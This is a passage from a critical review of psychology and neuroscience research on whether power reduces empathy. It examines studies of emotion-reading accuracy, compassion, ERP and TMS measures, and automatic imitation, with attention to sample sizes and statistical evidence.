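The best-known face-to-face studies are by the psychologist Sara Snodgrass. In 1985 she asked whether "women's intuition" might come from being in a subordinate role. She randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the boss and the other the subordinate, and had them work together. Each person then rated themselves, their partner, and how they thought their partner saw them. Subordinates were better at judging how their bosses saw them, while bosses were better at judging how their subordinates saw themselves. Both results concern judgements about the subordinate, which is a clue to their cause.

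Boucher, Hancock and Dunham repeated the procedure with 20 face-to-face pairs, in which the boss interviewed the subordinate for a job. The ratings covered 13 items, such as who had been dominant and who had enjoyed the conversation. Accuracy is the correlation between the 13 guesses and the other person's 13 answers.

But some of this accuracy comes from knowing what people in a given role are usually like. Almost anyone could predict that an interviewee will rate low on control of the conversation, without noticing anything about that particular person. Subtracting the average rating for each item removes the effect of this general knowledge and leaves what people understood about their own partner.

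| Judgement | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate on how the boss sees them | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Boss on how the subordinate sees them | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Subordinate on how the boss sees himself or herself | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Boss on how the subordinate sees himself or herself | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Most of the bosses' apparent insight into their subordinates disappears. Subordinates score 0.26 and bosses 0.13, averaged over both kinds of judgement. The difference is statistically significant but comes from only 20 pairs. At first sight, this supports the idea that people who depend on a boss learn to read the boss.

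However, how accurately someone reads emotions in a conversation also depends on how openly the other person shows them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boss and an assistant are both typical readers of emotion. The boss feels free to show irritation or pleasure, so a typical reader identifies his feelings 80% of the time. The assistant is more guarded, so a typical reader identifies hers 60% of the time. The assistant will then score 80% and the boss 60%, although they are equally skilled.

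Researchers can check for this by playing recordings of the conversation to outsiders. If the outsiders also read the boss's emotions correctly 80% of the time and the assistant's 60% of the time, the whole difference comes from how clearly each person expresses emotion. If they read the boss correctly only 70% of the time, the assistant has picked up something they missed. She may be more skilled or more motivated, or she may know him better.

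Hall, Latu and colleagues found only three studies that fully dealt with the problem. In the earliest, by Alkire and colleagues in 1968, members of a college sorority and newcomers who hoped to join described shapes to each other without showing them. The members understood the newcomers better than the newcomers understood the members. Independent listeners then did the same task from the tapes, and their results showed that the members had described the shapes less clearly. The newcomers' low scores might therefore have had nothing to do with their ability to understand.

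The other two studies, by Snodgrass and colleagues in 1998 and by Hall and colleagues in 2006, concerned nonverbal messages. In both, the partner's clarity accounted for the perceiver's accuracy. In the 2006 study, superiors at first seemed to read their partners less accurately, but the subordinates had sent more ambiguous messages. In the sorority, the higher-ranking women were hard to follow, so unclear expression can make either side look like a bad reader.

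Superiors may often be easier to read. Hall, Latu and colleagues summarise an earlier meta-analysis of nonverbal behaviour in which people of higher standing had more expressive faces and were better at posing emotions in the face and voice. That would inflate the scores of the subordinates who had to read them. *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy* notes that people also adjust what they show to suit their purposes. They react visibly to the other person's expressions too. A subordinate who sees the boss frown, for example, may immediately hide her doubts.

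A boss whose staff conceal their feelings will misjudge them even if he does well on the DANVA-2, so the practical result could be much the same as if he read emotions poorly. The remedy would be different, because training him to recognise expressions would not help much if his staff have good reason to hide their feelings. Asking them what they think might not work either, unless they can answer safely.

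### Social class

Research on social class offers disputed evidence that people at the top read others badly. In 2010, Kraus, Côté and Keltner reported that people of higher social class had lower empathic accuracy. Their paper included a testing task and live interactions, and for the interactions they tried to control for differences in expressiveness. Hall, Latu and colleagues object that this controlled for how expressive the partner was overall, not for how clearly the partner conveyed the particular feelings in question, since a lively person who talks with her hands may still show little embarrassment.

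Later results conflict. Deveney and colleagues (2018) did not find the same pattern in larger and more varied samples. Dietze and Knowles (2021), who ran the New York University experiment with objects on a screen, found that people of higher class were less accurate at reading emotions. But in the meta-analysis, which included the 2010 paper, people of higher socioeconomic status did better on standard tests. The studies behind that result go back to the 1950s and cover emotions in the voice, face and body.

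Class differences in test scores are hard to interpret, partly because class is correlated with many other things. People with more education have usually taken more tests, and a large vocabulary helps when the options include words such as "contemplative" or "aghast". Both would raise the scores of higher-class participants without making them better at understanding other people. Studies could also be biased in the other direction, for example if they recruit lower-class participants from an unusually able group, such as students at a selective university.

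Even a firm result about class would be weak evidence about power, since people can have one form of standing without another. Schmid Mast (2010), in *Interpersonal behaviour and social perception in a hierarchy*, describes an experiment with Hall in which people with dominant personalities tended to feel more in control during a discussion. The correlation was 0.40 or slightly higher for men in both roles and for women in the superior role, but only 0.15 for women in the subordinate role. If a dominant personality and a feeling of control can be so weakly related within a single experiment, family income is a poor guide to who has control over whom.

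Money also tends to make people less dependent on others. Schmid Mast cites work by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel that separated power over others from independence of others, which they called personal power. Power over others reduced stereotyping, whereas independence increased it. A rich person with no employees has plenty of independence but perhaps no one to give orders to. If well-off people read emotions less accurately, this may be because they need other people less, in which case we could infer little from it about a badly paid supervisor who sets everyone else's hours.

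## Do powerful people feel less at others' pain?

A manager can see that an employee is upset and not be troubled by it. Tests of how accurately people read emotions cannot detect this, so researchers who study empathic concern have to measure what people feel when they meet someone who is suffering. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers tell each other about an event that had caused them great emotional pain. Listeners who felt powerful responded less to their partner's distress than those who did not.

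### Strangers describing their suffering

The participants were 118 undergraduates. Each sat about two feet from a stranger of the same sex, and both wore heart monitors. Before talking, they rated their general sense of power on an eight-item scale, with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". They took turns telling their stories, for about five minutes each. About 30% of the stories concerned death or terminal illness, and many of the rest were about break-ups or family conflict. After each story, the talker rated how distressed they had felt. The listener rated their own distress and compassion, and guessed how distressed the talker had been.

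The table shows how strongly listeners' responses rose with the talker's distress. For example, 0.36 means that when the talker's distress was one standard deviation higher, the listener's was 0.36 standard deviations higher, or about half a point on the seven-point scale.

| Listener's response | Low-power listeners | High-power listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Own distress | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Compassion | 0.31 | −0.19 |
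| Calming control of the heart (RSA) | −0.22 | 0.37 |

Only the three positive figures differ significantly from zero. So the less powerful listeners felt more distress and more compassion when the talker was more upset, and the more powerful ones did not. The figures measure how closely a listener's feelings followed the talker's, so a powerful listener might have been mildly sympathetic throughout, but no more so towards someone in great distress than towards someone nearly calm.

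The third row concerns respiratory sinus arrhythmia (RSA), the speeding and slowing of the heart as a person breathes in and out. It reflects the vagus nerve's calming effect on the heart and tends to rise when people control their emotions. Van Kleef and colleagues tentatively suggest that powerful listeners were protecting themselves from the talker's distress. But a calmer heart can have other meanings, and in research on social class, Stellar and colleagues (2012) took a slowing heart as a sign of compassion.

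None of the listeners had any power over the person in front of them. Most felt fairly influential in general, with an average score of 5.19 out of 7. Even a listener one standard deviation below average scored 4.26, just above the midpoint. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, still describes this as a finding about "powerholders", under a heading that states without qualification that power decreases empathy and compassion.

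### Did powerful listeners miss the distress?

Van Kleef and colleagues checked whether powerful listeners had failed to notice that the talker was upset, which would make this another finding about accuracy. They correlated talkers' ratings of their own distress with listeners' guesses. The correlation was 0.22 for the more powerful half of the listeners and 0.24 for the less powerful half. They concluded that powerful people had noticed the distress about as well as others but were less moved by it.

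This is probably the best reading of the data, but it is not very secure. Both correlations are low, so more and less powerful listeners alike were poor judges of how distressed the stranger felt. With about 59 listeners in each half, the results would also fit a true difference between the correlations of around 0.35 in either direction. A second test used the full range of power scores and found an interaction of −0.14, in the direction of powerful people noticing less. This was not statistically significant, while the equivalent figure for listeners' own distress (−0.20) was only just significant. The two figures are too close to support a sharp contrast between noticing and feeling.

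Van Kleef and colleagues think the difference came from motivation. Listeners with a greater sense of power were less interested in getting to know their partner, and those who were less interested reported less distress and compassion. Once the researchers controlled for this interest, the low-power listeners' feelings no longer rose with the talker's distress. However, participants answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so feeling compassion may have made them want to be friends, rather than the other way around.

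Dull stories cannot explain the difference, because two coders who knew nothing about the listeners judged that the powerful ones had, on average, heard more intense stories. The powerful listeners were also happier before the conversation, but adjusting for this had little effect on the results. Other explanations remain because the study did not assign power at random. Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel influential may already have good social networks and less need for a new friend.

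### Brain responses to pictures of pain

Some later researchers used the power recall task and then measured event-related potentials (ERPs), the brain's average electrical response to an event. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the response to a picture, but other brain activity hides it on any single viewing. Averaging over 100 viewings cuts that other activity to about a tenth and leaves a wave of peaks and troughs. Researchers label these P for positive or N for negative, with a number for their order. P1 comes roughly an eighth of a second after the picture appears, and P3 comes after more than a third of a second.

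Painful pictures tend to produce a larger P3 than harmless ones. If power weakens empathy for pain, this gap should be smaller in people who have just recalled a time when they had power. An equal change in the response to both kinds of picture would not be evidence about empathy.

Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others’ Pain*, showed 38 students in China pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. They expected high power to weaken early brain responses to others' pain. Painful pictures produced a larger P3 brain response than harmless ones overall, but power did not reliably change the difference between responses to the two kinds of picture at any of the four stages they examined. The groups also rated the pain similarly. On a nine-point scale, the high-power group rated the painful pictures 4.5 points above the harmless ones,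 and the low-power group rated them 4.4 points above.

Ma and colleagues emphasise a different result, that the high-power group had a larger P1 to all the pictures (4.07 microvolts against 2.61). They take this to mean that power enhances early sensory processing. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) and they changed how they measured P1 after seeing the data, using the wave's peak instead of its average height as planned. P1 also did not differ between painful and harmless pictures, so even a firm result would be little evidence about empathy.

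The null result is also uncertain. With 19 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was very large (about d = 0.93). Ma and colleagues call the design underpowered. They also alternated participants between the two groups instead of assigning them at random, and had no neutral group.

A second experiment found a difference in the opposite direction from the popular claim. In *Exploring the relationship between social power and the ERP components of empathy*, Galang, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) used a double-blind version of the recall task, which reduces the risk that the experimenter's expectations influence the results. Participants then sorted pictures of hands by whether the hand was in pain. Some pictures showed the hand as if it were the viewer's own, and others as an onlooker would see it.

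Painful pictures increased an earlier component, the N2, after both kinds of memory, but increased the P3 only after memories of having power. Galang and colleagues tentatively suggest that power leaves the first emotional response unchanged, while a lack of power may alter the later, more deliberate evaluation of someone's pain. On this account, recalling powerlessness may have made people's brains respond less to the difference between a hurt hand and an unhurt one. But a significant effect in only one condition does not establish that the two conditions differ, since the results may fall just on either side of the significance threshold. Without a neutral condition, it is also unclear whether recalling power raised the response or recalling powerlessness lowered it.

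These components may not measure concern. A 2018 meta-analysis by Coll found that the N2 does not reliably respond to other people's pain, so the P3 is the better measure of the two. Galang, Obhi and Jenkins (2019) asked whether such responses reflect empathy or viewers briefly mistaking the hand on the screen for their own. The P3 also increases with attention, and a surgeon might recognise an injury and attend closely to it without feeling sorry for the patient.

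*Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (Luo and Schnall, 2023), a conference poster from Cambridge, makes the clearest claim in favour of the popular view. It reported that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies, and that the effect depended on people's traits. A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, appears to describe the same research. In the first two studies, people looked at photographs of painful injections into someone's hand, and those with a greater sense of power showed less empathy. Two more studies randomly assigned people to play a manager or a subordinate before they saw the photographs. A fifth examined personality, and a separate experiment combined the recall task with ERPs and a test of helping.

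The role-play studies would be especially valuable because they could show whether power causes the difference, but the thesis abstract gives the direction of the result only for the first two studies, which did not manipulate power. Neither abstract includes effect sizes, and no journal article seems to have followed. Five consistent studies would outweigh the small ERP experiments if they were large and well designed, but the summary alone is not enough to judge whether they were.

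### People who order a shock

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) gave participants control over whether another person received a mildly painful electric shock, instead of showing them photographs. Each shock earned the participant an extra €0.05. As commanders, participants decided on every trial whether to order a shock, and as intermediaries, they passed on the experimenter's instruction. In both roles, someone else or, in some trials, a simple machine pressed the final button while the participant watched the victim's hand on a screen.

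Commanders felt more responsible than intermediaries. In the first experiment, participants rated their responsibility at about 81% when a person carried out their order, 82% when the machine did, and 56% when they relayed an instruction. But brain scans did not reveal a difference between the two roles in the response to the victim's pain. With usable scans from only 23 people, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large (d = 0.9 or more).

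Caspar and colleagues also compared these scans with those from an earlier experiment, in which other participants had pressed the shock button themselves. People who freely chose to press it showed more activity than commanders in some areas associated with empathy and social perception. This suggests that having someone else deliver the shock dulls the response to the victim, even when the commander is free to choose. However, this analysis compares different people in different experiments, and a more specific test gave weaker support for that conclusion. Using a pattern of brain activity that tracks the sight of other people's bodily pain, the researchers found a clear difference only between free button-pressers and intermediaries (d = 0.69). The difference between free button-pressers and commanders of a human was smaller and not significant (d = 0.42).

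Two further experiments used ERPs. In one, which analysed recordings from 30 people, the P3 response to the victim's pain was larger when participants commanded the machine than when they commanded a person. In the other, which analysed recordings from 20, it was about twice as large when participants commanded the machine (4.2 microvolts) as when they relayed an instruction to it (2.0 microvolts). Making the decision was therefore associated with a stronger response to pain, at least when no other human shared the blame. When a person carried out the order, the response did not differ significantly between commanders and intermediaries.

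Caspar and colleagues' results do not fit the idea that power simply makes people feel less at others' pain. A hospital director who closes a ward may feel little because she never meets the patients, or because the board approved the plan and a deputy will carry it out. Her power would be only an indirect cause, since it let her arrange things this way. If she had to decide alone and tell the patients herself, the same authority might make her feel more.

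In the first ERP experiment, some commanders ordered no shocks and others ordered one on every trial. Those with a weaker late response to the victim's pain tended to order more shocks (a correlation of −0.56), as did those who felt less responsible. The researchers could not analyse the brain responses of people who almost always made the same choice, so they left out 11 participants who had ordered very few shocks and 4 who had ordered nearly the maximum. These may well have been the people with the most and the least concern for the victim. Everyone also took a turn as the victim, so the commanders knew, or would soon know, what the shocks felt like, whereas powerful people outside the laboratory often have no such experience.

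### When questionnaires and brain responses disagree

The apparent result can reverse depending on how empathy is measured. In *Social class affects neural empathic responses*, Varnum, Blais and colleagues (2015) recorded ERPs from 58 people as they viewed neutral faces and faces in pain. They combined income, parents' education and self-rated social standing into a measure of socioeconomic status. People of higher status showed a smaller increase in an early component, the P2, in response to pain, but rated themselves as more compassionate on the concern scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

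| Measure | Correlation with socioeconomic status | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| P2 response to pain (strongest of nine electrode sites) | −0.28 | −0.50 to −0.02 |
| Self-rated empathic concern | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.52 |

Varnum and colleagues suggest that people of higher status may not realise that they are less empathic. This assumes the brain response is a better measure of empathy than the questionnaire. The two could measure different things, and in this sample questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to P2 responses overall. Someone might react weakly to a photograph of a stranger's face for a fifth of a second and still care a lot about a neighbour who is ill. Wealthier people may also just describe themselves more flatteringly.

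Both results are also fragile. The brain response was significantly related to status at only two of the nine sites, and income on its own was not significantly related to it at any. Stellar and colleagues had found the reverse for self-reports, with people of lower status reporting more compassion. This kind of status is also not the same as power, so the study is more useful as a warning about measurement than as evidence about powerful people.

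Self-reports can also exaggerate an effect. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) gave 146 students the power recall task and then asked how sensitive they felt to others' emotions. Students who had written about having power rated themselves much lower than those who had written about being under someone's control (averages of 4.14 and 5.33 out of 7, d = 1.45). But the groups differed much less in how powerful they felt (d = 0.55).

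These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that feeling powerful lowered empathy. Even if empathy depended only on felt power, so that each extra standard deviation of power lowered empathy by a full standard deviation, a difference of 0.55 in felt power would produce a difference of only 0.55 in empathy. Even allowing for some error in the power scale, most of the effect must have had another cause. Remembering dependence on someone may itself make people feel sensitive. The students had also just answered questions about how powerful they felt, which gave them a strong hint about the study's purpose.

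### Does imagining someone's feelings raise concern?

Powerful people may feel less concern because they do not imagine what others are going through. This explanation can be right only if perspective-taking affects concern, and many experiments appear to show that it does. In a typical experiment, participants hear an interview with a person in trouble. Researchers tell some participants to imagine how that person feels and others to stay objective and detached. The first group usually reports much more concern.

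Both groups are following instructions, so the comparison cannot show whether imagining raised concern or detachment lowered it. Power studies with no neutral group have the same problem. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) therefore looked for experiments that also included people given no special instructions. They collected 177 effect sizes from 85 papers, including unpublished work.

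Telling people to stay objective reduced their concern for someone in distress, but telling them to imagine that person's feelings did not significantly increase it. Most corrections for publication bias left these conclusions unchanged. People apparently feel concern without prompting when they hear about one person in distress. In one experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues describe, participants given no instructions rated their empathy at an average of 5.67 out of 7, and those told to stay objective still averaged 5.07.

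Power could therefore reduce a manager's concern for an employee if it led the manager to do what the "objective" participants did and keep the employee's feelings out of mind. Merely forgetting to make a special effort to imagine those feelings should make little difference, because the effort adds little concern. Managers sometimes have reason to keep feelings out of mind. For example, someone who must choose 20 people for redundancy may find the job easier if they think about costs and job titles.

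The evidence is limited because the participants were mostly college students. The "objective" instructions also tell people not to get caught up in the victim's feelings, so some may have reported less concern because they thought they should. Concern might also increase more when the victim is a rival or one of thousands. Two research groups have found that longer compassion training increases helping, which suggests that people can feel more than they ordinarily do.

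Trying to understand someone may not be enough to make a powerful person feel for them. Van Kleef and colleagues arranged conversations in which they asked every listener to try to understand what the other person had gone through. The powerful listeners guessed the talker's distress about as well as the rest, but they did not feel more compassion when the talker was more distressed.

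## Does power weaken the brain's mirroring of others' actions?

Researchers can ask people how much compassion they feel, but they have to measure motor resonance because people do not notice it in themselves. In the best-known experiment, people who had just recalled having power showed a weaker response than people who had recalled being under someone's control. Journalists soon presented this as evidence that power reduces empathy. Later tests with a different measure gave conflicting results, and it is unclear how closely either measure relates to empathy.

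### From a magnetic pulse to a twitch

When someone squeezes a ball, the motor cortex, a strip of brain tissue that controls movement, sends signals through the spinal cord to the hand. Watching another person squeeze a ball seems to make the same part of the motor cortex slightly easier to activate, though not enough to move the hand. Researchers can detect this change with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces an electric current in the brain. If the coil is over the area that controls the hand, a muscle in the hand on the other side of the body twitches. Researchers keep the strength of the pulse constant, so a larger twitch means the route from the motor cortex to the muscle was more excitable when the pulse arrived.

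In *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, Farwaha and Obhi (2019) put electrodes over a muscle at the base of the right thumb to record the electrical size of each twitch. They then placed the coil over the left motor cortex and lowered its strength to the minimum that still produced a visible twitch, of about one millivolt, on more than half of the pulses. In the first block, participants counted the seconds a cross stayed on a screen while the coil delivered 30 pulses. In the second, they watched videos and counted how many times a right hand squeezed a rubber ball. The coil delivered another 30 pulses when the hand was squeezing hardest.

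The measure of motor resonance is the percentage change in the average twitch from the first block to the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's twitches average 1.0 millivolts during the cross and 1.2 during the squeezing. Then

change = (1.2 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 20%.

Researchers need to compare each person with their own baseline because the size of the twitch varies between people for reasons unrelated to mirroring, such as the distance from the coil to the brain.

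The twitch can also grow for reasons other than mirroring. A squeezing hand is more interesting than a cross, and an alert person may twitch more. Researchers can check for this by also recording from a muscle that the observed action does not use. Hétu, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Behavioral and TMS Markers of Action Observation Might Reflect Distinct Neuronal Processes* that the effect of watching an action seems to appear only in muscles that the action involves. Farwaha and Obhi recorded only from the thumb muscle, so they could not make this check.

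The strength of the pulse also matters. Loporto, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Reflecting on Mirror Mechanisms*, found motor resonance only with low-intensity pulses. They argue that strong pulses can directly activate the fibres leading to the spinal cord, so the twitch reflects less of what is happening in the cortex. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* reports conflicting findings for complex, goal-directed actions such as grasping a mug. Squeezing a ball is closer to grasping a mug than to lifting a finger. According to the same paper, the best settings are still in dispute.

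### The rubber-ball experiment

Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) used this method in *Power changes how the brain responds to others*. They gave 45 people the power recall task, randomly assigning each to a high-power, low-power or neutral group. Everyone then watched a hand squeeze a rubber ball. The high-power group showed less motor resonance than the low-power group.

The neutral group's motor resonance fell between that of the other two groups, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's press release *Laurier-led study helps explain why the boss ignores you* (2013). But the Association for Psychological Science's article *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* reports that the neutral group did not differ significantly from either group. The experiment therefore cannot show whether recalling power lowered motor resonance, recalling powerlessness raised it, or both.

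This uncertainty is expected with so few people. If the groups were equal, each had 15 members, and a difference between two groups had to reach about d = 0.75 to be significant. Farwaha and Obhi later based their own sample size on an effect of d = 1.19, citing this experiment among others. If the high-power and low-power groups truly differed by that much and the neutral group lay exactly halfway between them, the neutral group would differ from each by about 0.6. An experiment this small would miss such a difference about two times in three, and would tend to exaggerate any effect it did detect.

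Publicity about the study went well beyond the twitches it measured. In the press release, Obhi suggested that the result could explain why some chief executives cannot remember a junior employee's name. A report carried by the radio station WSHU (2013) concluded that people who felt powerful had more trouble getting inside another person's head. The psychologist Dacher Keltner, who was not involved, told National Public Radio that "power diminishes all varieties of empathy". But the participants had only watched a hand, without having to remember anyone's name or work out what anyone was thinking.

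*Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014), in the University of Toronto's student newspaper, The Varsity, was more careful and said scientists recommended repeating the experiment with more people. No larger direct replication seems to have followed.

### Five experiments on automatic imitation

Farmer and colleagues tested a related idea using reaction times instead of TMS. If power weakens mirroring, seeing a hand on a screen move a different finger from the one they have to move should slow powerful people less than others. A London team ran the first four experiments, and a San Diego team ran the fifth.

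| Experiment | People analysed | What the researchers varied | Slowing caused by the wrong finger | Bayes factor for "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Status of the person on the screen | 9 ms | 5.9 |
| 2 | 23 | The same, with each person shown in a separate block | 26 ms | 6.1 |
| 3 | 22 | Status of virtual characters compared with the participant | 42 ms | 3.8 |
| 4 | 31 | Power of virtual characters over the participant, or the reverse | 39 ms | 6.9 |
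| 5 | 143 | Participants' own sense of power, using the recall task | 52 ms | 6.6 |

In the first two experiments, participants learned that one woman was a successful West End actor and the other a waitress whose boss had warned her about her work. In the third, they played a letter game against two virtual characters, one who always beat them and one who always lost. In the fourth, either a character chose cards that set the participant's reward, or the participant chose for the character. Neither status nor power significantly changed how much people imitated in any of the five experiments.

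A non-significant result may just mean that a study was too small, so Farmer and colleagues also calculated **Bayes factors**. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here,

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is one.

A value of 1 favours neither hypothesis. By a common convention, a value above 3 is some evidence and one above 10 is strong evidence. The factor of 6.6 in Experiment 5 means that the results were 6.6 times as probable if power had no effect as if it had one. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 87% confident that there is no effect (6.6 / 7.6). Someone who had been 80% sure of an effect (odds of 4 to 1) should now be 62% confident that there is none (odds of 6.6 to 4).

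The 3.8 for Experiment 3 looks like a mistake. The reported difference was zero, and with 22 people the same formula gives about 6.1, so the evidence for no effect was probably stronger than the published figure suggests.

A more important problem is that a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. Farmer and colleagues used a standard setting that puts half of the probability on effects larger than one standard deviation. Few effects in social psychology are that large, so this alternative was likely to fit the data worse than the null hypothesis. If the alternative puts half of its probability on effects smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, Experiment 5 gives a Bayes factor of only about 2. The experiments are good evidence against a large effect of power on automatic imitation, but they don't rule out a small one.

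The popular claim is about power in the person watching, but the first three experiments varied the status of the person on the screen. Experiment 4 did vary the participants' power, but a check on whether this had worked gave an odd result. Participants reportedly rated themselves most in charge after the character had made the choices. This may be a labelling error, since they also rated that character as more powerful.

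### What happened in Experiment 5

Experiment 5 is the closest to the rubber-ball experiment because it used the same kind of recall task. Of the 146 students, 56 were in the high-power group, 60 in the low-power group and 30 in the neutral group. In this version of the imitation task, they responded by lifting a finger off a key instead of pressing one.

The high-power group took 477 milliseconds on average to respond, the low-power group 446 and the neutral group 424. The high-power group was significantly slower than the neutral group (p = 0.02) but not the low-power group (p = 0.07). Farmer and colleagues suggest that recalling power made people less attentive or less motivated. The slowing was about the same whether the hand moved the same finger or the other one, so it did not affect the measure of imitation. The data rule out a difference in imitation between the high-power and low-power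 groups much larger than d = 0.4 in either direction.

The slower responses may mean that recalling power makes people pay less attention to a tedious task. If so, inattention could also have shrunk participants' twitches in the rubber-ball experiment as they watched a ball-squeezing video for the thirtieth time, without any specific effect on mirroring.

However, Experiment 5 may not have measured imitation very well. On half of the trials, the finger on the screen changed colour instead of moving, to separate the effect of seeing a movement from the effect of having one's attention drawn to a finger. If people were imitating, a moving finger should have interfered more than a coloured one. The two interfered about equally, which suggests that much of the 52-millisecond effect came from attention. The first four experiments had no such control. Farmer and colleagues reply that other social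 influences, such as friendly or hostile words, have changed performance on similar finger tasks, so these tasks can detect social effects.

### Instagram leaders and followers

Obhi's laboratory, by then at McMaster University, continued to find differences. In the 2019 experiment, Farwaha and Obhi asked 38 students to log in to Instagram and write down how many accounts followed them and how many they followed. They classified students with more followers than accounts they followed as "leaders" and those with fewer as "followers", so someone with 510 followers who followed 500 accounts would count as a leader. After the researchers excluded 11 people, mostly because their twitches were unclear, 13 leaders and 14 followers remained.

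The followers' twitches grew by 13.9% on average while they watched the ball, and the leaders' shrank by 26.2%. The difference was large (d = 1.15, approximate 95% CI 0.3 to 2.0).

The pattern is strange for a result that appears to support the rubber-ball finding. A lack of mirroring should leave the twitch about where it was, but the leaders' twitches fell by a quarter. The followers' twitches rose, but individual scores varied so much that the rise was not clearly different from zero (t = 1.3), so the most reliable change on the main measure was the leaders' drop. A second analysis, which normalised the twitches within each half of the session, found clear growth among the followers and almost no change among the leaders. It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from 27 people when the two analyses give different results for about half of them.

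The researchers also could not randomly assign people to be popular. Having many followers is a form of status, or at best a mixture of status and influence, because it does not let a person give those followers orders.

Farwaha and Obhi used the imitation task in two papers published in 2021. In *The Effects of Online Status on Self-Other Processing*, they found that Instagram followers imitated more than leaders. A second experiment found that this difference depended on people thinking about their status beforehand. In *The effects of socioeconomic status and situational power on self-other processing*, they recruited people from the local community and gave them the power recall task. People imitated more if they had recalled low rather than high power, and people of lower social class imitated more than those of higher class. The two effects seemed to be separate, because the influence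 of recalled power did not depend on class.

The second paper directly contradicts Experiment 5 of Farmer and colleagues. The difference may be due to the sample. Farwaha (2021), in *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, a doctoral thesis that brings the series together, stresses the use of community volunteers instead of university students, and people who have been employees or supervisors for years may have more vivid memories of power to draw on. Chance or differences between the versions of the task could also explain the conflict. The positive results for recalled power, in both twitches and reaction times, come from research led by Obhi, so an independent repeat of the 2021 study would be more useful than another variation on it.

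### Social class and a rhythm over the motor cortex

In *Social Class Affects Mu-Suppression during Action Observation*, Varnum, Blais and Brewer (2015) measured mirroring in a third way, using the mu rhythm, which electrodes pick up over the motor cortex at about 8 to 13 cycles per second. This rhythm weakens when people move and, to a lesser extent, when they watch someone else move. The researchers recorded the weakening while people watched a hand open and close, and analysed data from 56 of them.

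Participants of higher socioeconomic status showed less weakening of the rhythm (correlation 0.29, approximate 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.51). Excluding one unusual participant raised the correlation to 0.38. It was weakest (0.17, not significant) over the left side of the brain, where the response to a right hand is usually strongest, and Varnum and colleagues say they are not certain why. The study is consistent with the idea that people with more resources mirror others less, but it does not establish cause, and people of high social class do not necessarily have power over anyone.

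### Who smiles back at whom?

Research on faces makes the simple claim harder to sustain, because the response depends on the rank of both people. Carr, Winkielman and Oveis (2013), in *Transforming the Mirror*, put participants in a high-power, low-power or neutral state and showed them happy and angry faces. They described some of the people in the videos as having powerful jobs and others as having jobs with little power. Electrodes recorded tiny movements in the muscles that produce smiles and frowns. *Facial mimicry in its social setting* summarises the results for the smiling muscle:

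| Participant's state | Happy face, powerful person | Happy face, less powerful person | Angry faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power | Did not smile back | Smiled back | Smiled more at powerful people |
| Low power | Smiled | Smiled | Smiled |

Participants in the high-power state returned the smiles of less powerful people, whom the boss in the press release ignores. They did not smile back at their equals, but reacted to an equal's anger with something like a smile. Low-power participants smiled at everyone, including people who looked angry. Smiling at an angry face is the opposite of mirroring it, and a nervous employee might do it to placate a manager.

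Posture can work the same way. Farmer and colleagues describe research by Tiedens and Fragale in which people tended to respond to an expansive posture by making themselves smaller, and to a constricted one by spreading out. They also preferred partners who did this to partners who copied them. An employee who keeps her elbows in while her manager sprawls in his chair is paying attention to him even though she isn't mirroring him.

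People sometimes copy their superiors. Farmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and Chartrand in which participants copied the gestures of a "leader" more than those of a "worker", but only if they were people who carefully monitor the impression they make. Each group had only about ten people. Farwaha's thesis also reports that Instagram leaders copied an online partner's behaviour less than followers did.

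### Do twitches and reaction times measure the same thing?

The null results on automatic imitation count strongly against the rubber-ball finding only if the two tasks measure the same process. Hétu and colleagues tested this by having the same 14 people do both. Participants watched videos of an index or little finger pressing a key. In one task, the researchers used TMS to measure how well the motor system distinguished between the two movements. In the other, they timed how quickly participants pressed a key when they saw the finger they were using or the other one move.

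For the index finger, both tasks showed the expected effect on average. Watching an index finger move increased the twitch in the matching muscle more than watching a little finger did, and people responded about 8 milliseconds faster when the finger they saw matched the one they had to use. But people with a stronger effect on one task did not have a stronger effect on the other. The correlation was −0.43 for the index finger, which was opposite to the expected direction and not significant, and 0.08 for the little finger.

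With 14 people, the 95% confidence interval for the index finger runs from about −0.78 to 0.13, which makes a strong positive relation unlikely, at least for these versions of the tasks. The interval for the little finger runs from about −0.47 to 0.59, so a fairly strong positive relation remains possible there.

The measures might differ because people in the TMS task watch with their muscles at rest, whereas those in the imitation task have to suppress a wrong movement while making the right one. Someone with strong motor resonance and good self-control could get the same imitation score as someone with weak resonance and poor self-control. If recalling power reduced both resonance and control, the two effects could cancel out in that score.

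Hogeveen (2010), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Motor Resonance and Nonconscious Mimicry*, found only a moderate correlation between motor resonance and how much people naturally copied someone else in conversation, and concluded that social, emotional and motivational factors probably also contribute to this copying.

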